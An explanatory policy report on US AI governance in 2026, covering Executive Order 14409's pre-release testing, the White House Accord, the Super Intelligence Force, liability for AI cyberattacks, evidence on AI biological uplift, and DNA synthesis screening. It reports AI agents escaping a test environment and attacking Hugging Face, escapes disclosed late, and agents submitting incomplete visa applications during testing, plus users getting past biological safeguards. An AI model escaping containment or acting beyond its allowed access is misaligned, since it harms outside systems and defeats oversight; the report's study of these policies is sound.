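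Three departments had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the tests and design a voluntary framework with developers. They were the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose which outside organisations get it early.

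The order provides for government access "up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", not 30 days before public release, as news reports often describe it. Those partners may then have the model for some time before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government a few days. The order also gives nobody the power to stop the release if the tests go badly.

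Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both the draft and the final text explicitly forbid that approach. The actual clause is slightly narrower, and provides only that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress could still create such a system, and a president could still look for authority elsewhere.

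The NSA's classified test measures what a model can do, so it could cover a small but dangerous model that a public limit on computation would miss. But coverage is easier to predict with a public limit. Under the NSA's test, a developer may not know until late in training whether its model is covered, and outsiders may never know.

The order's main gap concerns biology. *Five Things*, from the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), calls the review "squarely cyber-focused" and says biological risks are conspicuously out of scope. The order's text supports this, since a model would not qualify for review just because it could coach somebody through making a pathogen, however well it did so. Many such models might qualify anyway, because the most capable general-purpose systems tend to be good at both biology and hacking, but specialised biological design tools (models trained on biological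 data that propose proteins, genes or genomes) almost certainly would not. The order does not name CAISI, which has experience of biological testing, and gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role.

The NSA's role also creates a conflict of interest. The same newsletter cites a press report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to help it use Mythos in cyber operations. An agency that wants hacking tools for itself will be a knowledgeable tester, but it may be slow to tell software makers about the vulnerabilities it finds. The order requires appropriate limits on how the government uses the models it receives, and leaves the details to the framework.

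Lawyers expect the arrangement to become more binding than it now appears. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says it could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and suggests that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises how much institutional structure the order creates. TechTarget adds that companies with government contracts may feel they have to take part. This is plausible, since a contractor rarely wants to be the only firm to refuse its customer's request.

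### What the government has done under Order 14409

The clearest results so far concern defence against hackers. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power networks, could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. In mid-July, Carrier Management (2026) reported that the administration had set up a group of leading AI developers and essential service providers to do this kind of work. By September, the clearinghouse was called Gold Eagle and the Treasury was helping to run it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

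The testing framework is harder to assess. Egypt's Shorouk News article *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* cites an unnamed official, quoted by Bloomberg, as saying that Lutnick, Kratsios of OSTP and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross discussed pre-release tests under the order at a White House meeting in November. This suggests that the work was continuing, but the account doesn't include how many models the NSA had tested or what it had found.

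### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026, public worry had shifted from people using AI to break into computers to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) breaking in without being instructed to. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other developers had disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with six of them.

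*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also build large models, or any Chinese developer.

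The Accord commits the companies to four layers of control but sets no dates for them. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. The White House gave these dates in a statement, reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed in December |
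|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor models in training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent hacking and unintended access to systems | Announce a plan for the controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
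| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the team and the auditor, and receive their reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the layers in more detail. Unlike Order 14409, the Accord covers biological and chemical threats. The December statement also included biosecurity, although the Reuters version omitted the mention. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, printed the full sentence, in which the companies announce a "roadmap and timeline" for controls in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity".

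These are mostly deadlines for starting work. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and publishing a timetable for controls, even if the auditor has not yet audited anything and the controls don't yet exist. The statement gives no date for a first audit report. Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can audit a system before it is in place. But the signatories had already promised the controls in September, and Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already have internal safety teams.

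The standards matter more than the dates. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published rules that the company did not write, but here each company promises "minimum internal standards", so an auditor could truthfully find that a firm had met its own weak standard. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which would help. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

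The Accord says that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding". Biden had earlier obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and Wiles.

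The Force coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. That period began when it adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at the same meeting the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

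The Force itself can only advise and coordinate, but some of its leaders run agencies with legal powers. Ferguson's FTC, for example, can investigate and sue companies. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the Force's main contact at the department.

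Clayton has talked about the Force as though it were a regulator. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says Americans want to know the government is requiring AI laboratories to address any harms. His example was Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and prevent a repeat. He said "If your product does that, you are responsible," and did not accept an agent's autonomy as an excuse for its maker.

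He also said the Force was considering whether to require incident reports. As of mid-November, the administration had not announced any such requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Michael was working on national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

### Who pays for an AI cyberattack?

Without new rules, the administration has relied on lawsuits and existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause conflicts over who bears the cost. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether US law covers AI agents that act without instructions. A victim might sue the company that built an agent, the company that deployed it, or the company whose weak defences allowed it in, and each could blame the others.

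In November the Force recommended easing liability for some companies, but reports differ on who would benefit. In Shorouk News's version of the Bloomberg report, officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the relief is for victims, and that the Force wants regulators not to take enforcement action against organisations whose reasonable defences AI has overwhelmed.

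Geller's version is probably closer to the recommendation, because he quotes the Force on organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". It also fits CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report on a 12 November meeting. The report describes options to let infrastructure providers disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. A hospital that fears a fine may hide a breach, so sparing it makes sense if the aim is to learn about attacks quickly. But sparing the developer whose agent broke in would weaken the main sanction the administration says it relies on.

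In either version, this is advice to agencies about their own enforcement, so it doesn't stop a private victim from suing. Companies that share information about threats also depend on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

### The argument over voluntary arrangements

Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that it is quicker to set up and easier to update than mandatory rules. The Accord needed six signatures, whereas the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a mandatory reporting rule and never finished it. The NSA can also change its threshold as models improve, without a public rulemaking. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

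Given CAISI's experience, access is a better argument for voluntary cooperation than speed. A company may hand over a model and explain its faults if it trusts the government, but may have its lawyers send only the minimum if it fears punishment. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed without holding developers back. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Google took a similar position in March 2025, when it asked the administration for voluntary evaluations led by the Commerce Department and NIST and warned against overbroad disclosure rules.

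Kupor also argues, in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would carry on. That is a reason not to halt development, but a much weaker reason to oppose compulsory testing. If Sacks is right that a 30-day review need not delay a release, requiring every company to undergo one would not add much delay.

Anthropic argued in its March 2025 submission that developers should be "required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical national security risks. By June 2026 the government had found the risks serious enough for a presidential order, but it still only asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. Amodei signed the Accord anyway, while telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

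Critics outside the industry doubt that companies will police themselves when doing so is against their interests. At a conference in December, Kraft Heinz chief executive Steve Cahillane called for better oversight than self-policing, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI needed rules as toys, aviation and shipping do (*AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs*, 2026). Asked who should pay, Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, compared the question to whether computer makers should be liable when somebody uses their devices to cause harm. The comparison works when a criminal misuses a model, but not well when an agent attacks a stranger's network without being asked to.

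Some evidence supports the critics. According to CNA's report, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further escapes after the Hugging Face attack, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Voluntary reporting worked poorly in these cases, but this doesn't prove that a legal duty would have worked, since some companies may not have noticed the escapes.

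Voluntary promises also apply only to the companies that make them. Clayton has said more companies may join the Accord, but careless developers have the least reason to sign, and nobody can require them to under a voluntary arrangement.

The public may not learn how well the signatories are complying. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and audit reports under the Accord go to a committee of the company's own board. Kupor has responded that the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they’ve done their work". He has suggested that officials could check compliance themselves and pursue enforcement. That would address much of the criticism, but the Accord gives officials no right to inspect anything.

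Other critics think even voluntary review gives the state too much power. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) warns that Order 14409 encourages groupthink among security agencies, lets favoured companies shape the rules and lets officials see more of companies' proprietary algorithms and weights. The paper favours having developers work directly with the people who maintain vulnerable software, as Anthropic did when it shared Mythos with selected organisations under Project Glasswing. This approach may well find and fix flaws faster than a federal clearinghouse, but it lets the developer decide who gets protected first and does little about a model that causes harm during its own testing.

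## How might AI help someone make a dangerous biological agent?

Officials have worried about biological misuse of AI since at least Executive Order 14110, but experts disagree about how much today's AI helps. That depends on the type of AI, the user's skill and the laboratory work that follows.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which run on large language models (LLMs), can explain published science, help plan an experiment and suggest why one failed. Biological design tools analyse or propose DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

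Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains why chatbots and design tools raise different concerns. Chatbots mainly increase the number of people who might be able to make a known pathogen, for which medicines may already exist. Some design tools could also increase the worst possible harm, because they might help a skilled user create a pathogen that existing medicines and surveillance can't handle. RAND (2026), a research institute, adds another category of help, getting past the controls on dangerous materials.

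Design tools are small compared with frontier models. Evo 2, the largest when Hopkins wrote, took 2.25 × 10^24 operations to train, about 2% of Order 14110's general reporting threshold. This helps explain why the order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The distinction is becoming less useful as AI agents learn to run specialised software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools in one project, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. A novice who cannot operate a design tool might then ask an agent to do it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) makes an initial assessment of this possibility and recommends targeted tests of agents' design abilities.

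### A design still has to be built

A genome that a model proposes is only a computer file. Someone has to obtain the DNA, assemble it, get it to work in living cells and test whether the result behaves as predicted. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that predicted dangers need this testing as much as predicted benefits do, so an alarming design may turn out to be harmless.

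*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in August, is the best evidence that design tools can produce a working virus. The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, then made some of them and tested them on bacteria. In the preprint, they reported that 16 of about 300 designs worked. Brian Hie, one of the researchers, told Science News, in *AI generated its first working genome*, that AI had never before successfully generated an entire genome.

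A success rate of about one in twenty is impressive, since King and colleagues note that a single mutation can disable even the simplest genome. But most of the designs failed, and only experiments could show which ones. The team were specialists with a good laboratory, working on viruses that don't infect people. Their result doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same work, or that a tool could design a virus able to spread among humans, who are much more complicated hosts.

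### The trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of chatbots in a real laboratory, a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. 77 were randomly assigned to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

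Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks using harmless materials. Three of the tasks modelled the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

| Outcome | LLMs and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
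| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and superforecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups' results on the core tasks differ by one person, which chance could easily explain. But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

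After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs could therefore somewhat reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely for these people and these models. The LLM group also got further before failing. A larger share of that group completed the step at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

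Participants' conversations with the models help explain the modest result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes about the sequences and materials for assembling DNA. LLM users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. Novices often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one that sounds confident. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

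The trial may overstate the danger because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. It may also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

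Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but it is slow. The study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The post proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the cheaper tests that companies run before each release are reliable.

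### What developers report

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Many also have safety policies that set thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Written tests were once enough to show that a model fell short of a dangerous level, because models knew less than experts, but they no longer are. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

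Some companies have therefore tested how much their models help people write plans. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those using AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The assessors considered none of the plans fully viable. The benefit was much clearer than in the laboratory trial with novices, but the two results don't contradict each other, because this trial involved more skilled people, newer models and only written plans.

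Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is more reassuring but rests on weaker evidence. The company gave ten novices its Beam model and ten others Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. It scored their plans for reconstructing a virus against 14 indicators. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift". The analysis had no group working without AI, so it could not directly measure how much either model helped. With 20 people and one extreme score, it also could not reliably show whether Beam was more dangerous than Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

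The word "material" is another difficulty. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how much help to a novice is enough to matter, so two companies could get the same result and disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company that wants to release the model usually makes that judgement.

Anthropic treats some biological skills as too dangerous for general release. In August 2026 it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a useful step in developing drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not offer protein design and similar research skills for general use in its most capable model.

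### How large is the risk now?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the models of that time had already raised the risk. They want tests based on the key elements of successfully making a weapon, but doubt that better tests alone will prevent a catastrophe. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) similarly says that LLMs can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Steph Guerra, who led an August 2026 RAND report on AI and biosecurity, was calmer, telling Axios that biological capabilities are advancing very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

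Part of this disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists gain from laboratory work and often can't put into words. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops most would-be attackers, a chatbot that answers every exam question correctly may change little. The novice trial supports this view, although more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

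People also have different attackers in mind. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks one speciality, or a well-funded group. These people already have much of the tacit knowledge, so advice on a specific problem could help them more. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but warns that recruiting them is harder and that success in original research is difficult to define.

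The probability of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out and what could stop them, as well as on laboratory skill, so even a good measurement of skill would not be enough to estimate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which LLMs made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. After they learned the actual trial's result and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates moved closer together. METR adds that several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

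On this evidence, mid-2025 chatbots probably gave novices modest help, and claims that they had made bioweapons easy for anyone to produce look wrong. There is too little public evidence to be very confident either way about experts using late-2026 models. The possible harm is so large that governments have a reason to act before the risk is well measured. RAND's report focuses on events at least ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic, which has about seven million confirmed deaths.

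### Where a government can act

An attacker would have to complete several stages, and a government can try to stop them at each. RAND recommends nine overlapping measures because a determined person might get past any one of them.

| Point | What a government can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Test it for dangerous skills; have developers filter requests or restrict access | Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it |
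| The training data | Limit access to the most dangerous datasets | Open data also speeds up medical research |
| The DNA order | Have suppliers check both the sequence and the customer | Suppliers in other countries may not check |
| The laboratory | Restrict risky experiments and secure dangerous materials | Inspecting many laboratories takes staff and legal authority |
| The public health response | Detect outbreaks early; prepare tests, vaccines and treatments | It limits the damage but comes after the release |

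Safeguards on AI models can be useful without being perfect. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that people had got around its biological safeguards and regional access limits. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. The episode shows that legitimate researchers have reasons to want what the safeguards block.

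Data controls have a similar drawback. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about open data and tools, including those from universities, than about proprietary ones, which drug companies already restrict. She favours tiers of access, with the most dangerous datasets open only to legitimate scientists. Hopkins cites a precedent in GISAID, an international service for sharing influenza data that checks its users' identities.

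A strong public health response could also discourage an attack, since an attacker has less to gain if doctors can quickly contain the disease. It would help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents too, so money spent on it would not be wasted if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

### What the AI Action Plan chose

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) recalls, that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". Its section headed "Invest in Biosecurity" has three items, which Hopkins sets out:

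- Federally funded research institutions should have to use DNA suppliers and synthesis equipment with robust checks on sequences and customers, and the government should enforce this instead of relying on voluntary assurances.
- OSTP should bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.
- CAISI should work with security agencies and research institutions to build and update tests of AI models for national security risks.

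Two of the three items concern DNA orders and the third concerns the model. Elsewhere, the plan directed CAISI to test frontier systems in partnership with their developers. That wording could leave out design tools, most of which are far smaller. Hopkins thinks very few of these tools merit CAISI's attention, and that CAISI should concentrate on pandemic risks because testing for every biological harm would be too expensive. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI test the most capable design tools, including non-commercial ones.

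The plan treated biological data mostly as a resource to expand. It called for quality standards for training data and suggested sequencing the genomes of life on federal land to help train future models. It also proposed secure computing for restricted federal data, but it did not create a separate category for dangerous biological data. Hopkins recommends that any sequencing programme exclude potential pandemic pathogens or secure the data about them.

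None of the three biosecurity items dealt with laboratory experiments or outbreak response. President Trump had already ordered new limits on dangerous research in Executive Order 14292 of May 2025. The policy that followed in July 2026 covers experiments that would turn certain computer designs into real organisms, but it generally does not cover purely computational work. According to Nextgov, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI's use in biology.

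### Why DNA orders attract the most attention

DNA orders get this attention because they are the step where a design on a computer starts to become physical material. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA currently the "highest-leverage chokepoint" because almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on synthetic DNA or RNA. Checking an order works the same way whether the customer got the design from a chatbot, a specialised tool or a textbook. It can also stop someone who used a freely downloaded model, which the model's developer can no longer do.

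Screening DNA orders also has practical advantages. Suppliers are identifiable businesses with customer records, and some had agreed on a common screening protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, before the new US policy. The federal government could therefore build on existing practice, and it could use research grants to create demand for screened DNA without waiting for Congress. Screening also interferes much less with ordinary science than closing databases would.

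Screening has serious limits. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that screening is uneven around the world and that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Researchers reported in October 2025 that screening software could miss some AI-designed sequences, and the Congressional Research Service cites a similar warning from NIST. Screening new orders also doesn't secure the pathogens that laboratories already hold. The Federal Select Agent Program, a separate system with legal penalties, covers some of these.

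The US policy of November 2026 places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of the models that produce the designs. It also works through research funding. Earlier that year, a group that included AI companies, biotechnology developers and some members of the consortium asked Congress to make screening mandatory.

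## What must buyers and sellers of synthetic DNA do?

The US policy of 5 November 2026 will require federally funded life-science laboratories to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. Until its deadlines arrive, most screening depends on what suppliers have chosen or promised to do.

A customer orders synthetic DNA by sending a supplier a text file of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. Screening software checks the file for sequences of concern, which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, by comparing it with the sequences of known ones. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that after a match, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the material.

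### Voluntary guidance in 2010 and 2023

In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, so someone seeking a dangerous virus no longer necessarily needed a sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by the federal government and private bodies. By the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily.

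The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and the final version in October 2010. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) covered only suppliers of double-stranded DNA. It recommended but did not require that they check for sequences from organisms and toxins already under federal regulation.

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) repeated that recommendation but added that screening should expand to cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods improved. This is a better target than a list of organisms, because much of a dangerous organism's DNA is harmless by itself and a harmful gene can come from an unlisted organism. However, these sequences are much harder to screen for, because somebody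 has to know what each gene does.

The 2023 guidance also extended beyond the companies that make DNA. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, suppliers and resellers should verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern, and all parties should keep records of transfers. The guidance also covered benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Their manufacturers should verify buyers and identify sequences of concern before a machine makes them.

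All of this remained voluntary. Many suppliers followed the federal guidance through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose common protocol draws on it, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that screens may lose sales to a competitor that doesn't.

### The 2024 framework

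Section 4.4(b) of Executive Order 14110 was meant to change those incentives through research grants. It gave OSTP 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The order also directed NIST to begin work with industry on technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to plan stress tests of the system.

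OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline, which fell on a Saturday. OSTP presents it as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology.

The framework covered single- and double-stranded DNA and RNA, up to whole genomes of viruses and bacteria. OSTP defined suppliers broadly enough to include contract research companies and cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers. Otherwise, a customer might have avoided the framework by obtaining the same material from a company that sells research services.

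The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* summarizes the suppliers' duties as six actions. Suppliers had to attest publicly that they followed the framework, screen orders, check customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data from intruders. The duties applied to suppliers of federally funded researchers from 26 April 2025, nearly eighteen months after Biden signed the order.

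For the sequence check, software had to examine every window of 200 nucleotides. The gene for green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make cells glow, is 717 nucleotides long, so the software would check nucleotides 1 to 200, then 2 to 201, and so on, for a total of 518 overlapping windows. A supplier could use commercial, open-source or in-house software and, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), should apply any existing NIST standards. It could also exempt sequences that technically counted as being of concern but posed no known risk, and then did not have to verify the customer for that order. Without such an exemption, suppliers would spend much of their time investigating harmless orders.

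The framework was weak on proof because suppliers certified their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is three sentences long. The company acknowledges that federally funded researchers must use compliant suppliers, attests that it follows the framework, and promises to update the statement if anything changes. It may well have screened carefully, but a laboratory manager could not tell from this statement which software the company used or how often that software missed something.

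Makers of benchtop synthesisers also had to track the machines when they changed owners, and to sell the special chemicals used in them only to legitimate users. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) notes that the rule on chemicals applied even to owners who had bought a machine before the framework existed. Since a synthesiser is of little use without its chemicals, this gave manufacturers some control over machines they had already sold.

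### Executive Order 14292 and the missed deadline

Trump revoked Order 14110, which had commissioned the framework, before the framework's duties began on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, he signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research".

Most of that order concerns laboratory experiments. It restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. OSTP had 120 days to replace the existing research policy. The order also asked for better public reporting and, within 180 days, a strategy on dangerous research that receives no federal money. A separate part set terms for future grants, including loss of funding for violations.

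The executive order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework on DNA orders. Funding agencies would then have to ensure that researchers bought from suppliers that followed the new version, which the government would review at least every four years. Apart from the tougher enforcement terms, this was close to Biden's approach.

The deadline was 3 August 2025, and OSTP missed it by fifteen months. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, an outside commentary, suggests that after promising something bigger and more enforceable, the administration largely lost interest in biosecurity until a series of AI incidents in 2026 revived it. The eventual policy is also considerably more ambitious than the framework, and the agencies involved must have needed some time to agree on it.

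Lack of technical groundwork is a less convincing excuse. In June 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of companies and researchers, published its advice on the order, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*. EBRC recommended regular updates to the standards and reasonable ways to assess screening. It reported that NIST already had a set of test sequences for screening software, with pass and fail marks that industry generally supported, and asked the government to fund NIST to continue.

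### Which rules applied in the meantime?

For the eighteen months between the order and the new policy, it was hard to tell whether the 2024 framework was in force. ChinaTalk writes that the administration "nixed" it in 2025, but ASPR's official notice, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that departments "will revise or replace" the document and that the page would carry the new one when it was ready.

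The framework probably remained formally in effect, because an instruction to replace a policy doesn't itself repeal it, and later accounts describe the November 2026 policy as the replacement. But agencies had little reason to enforce a document that the president had ordered OSTP to rewrite, and suppliers had little reason to invest in meeting it. In practice, a laboratory's obligations depended on the conditions in its own grant. Suppliers still had to honour their attestations and could follow HHS's voluntary 2023 guidance.

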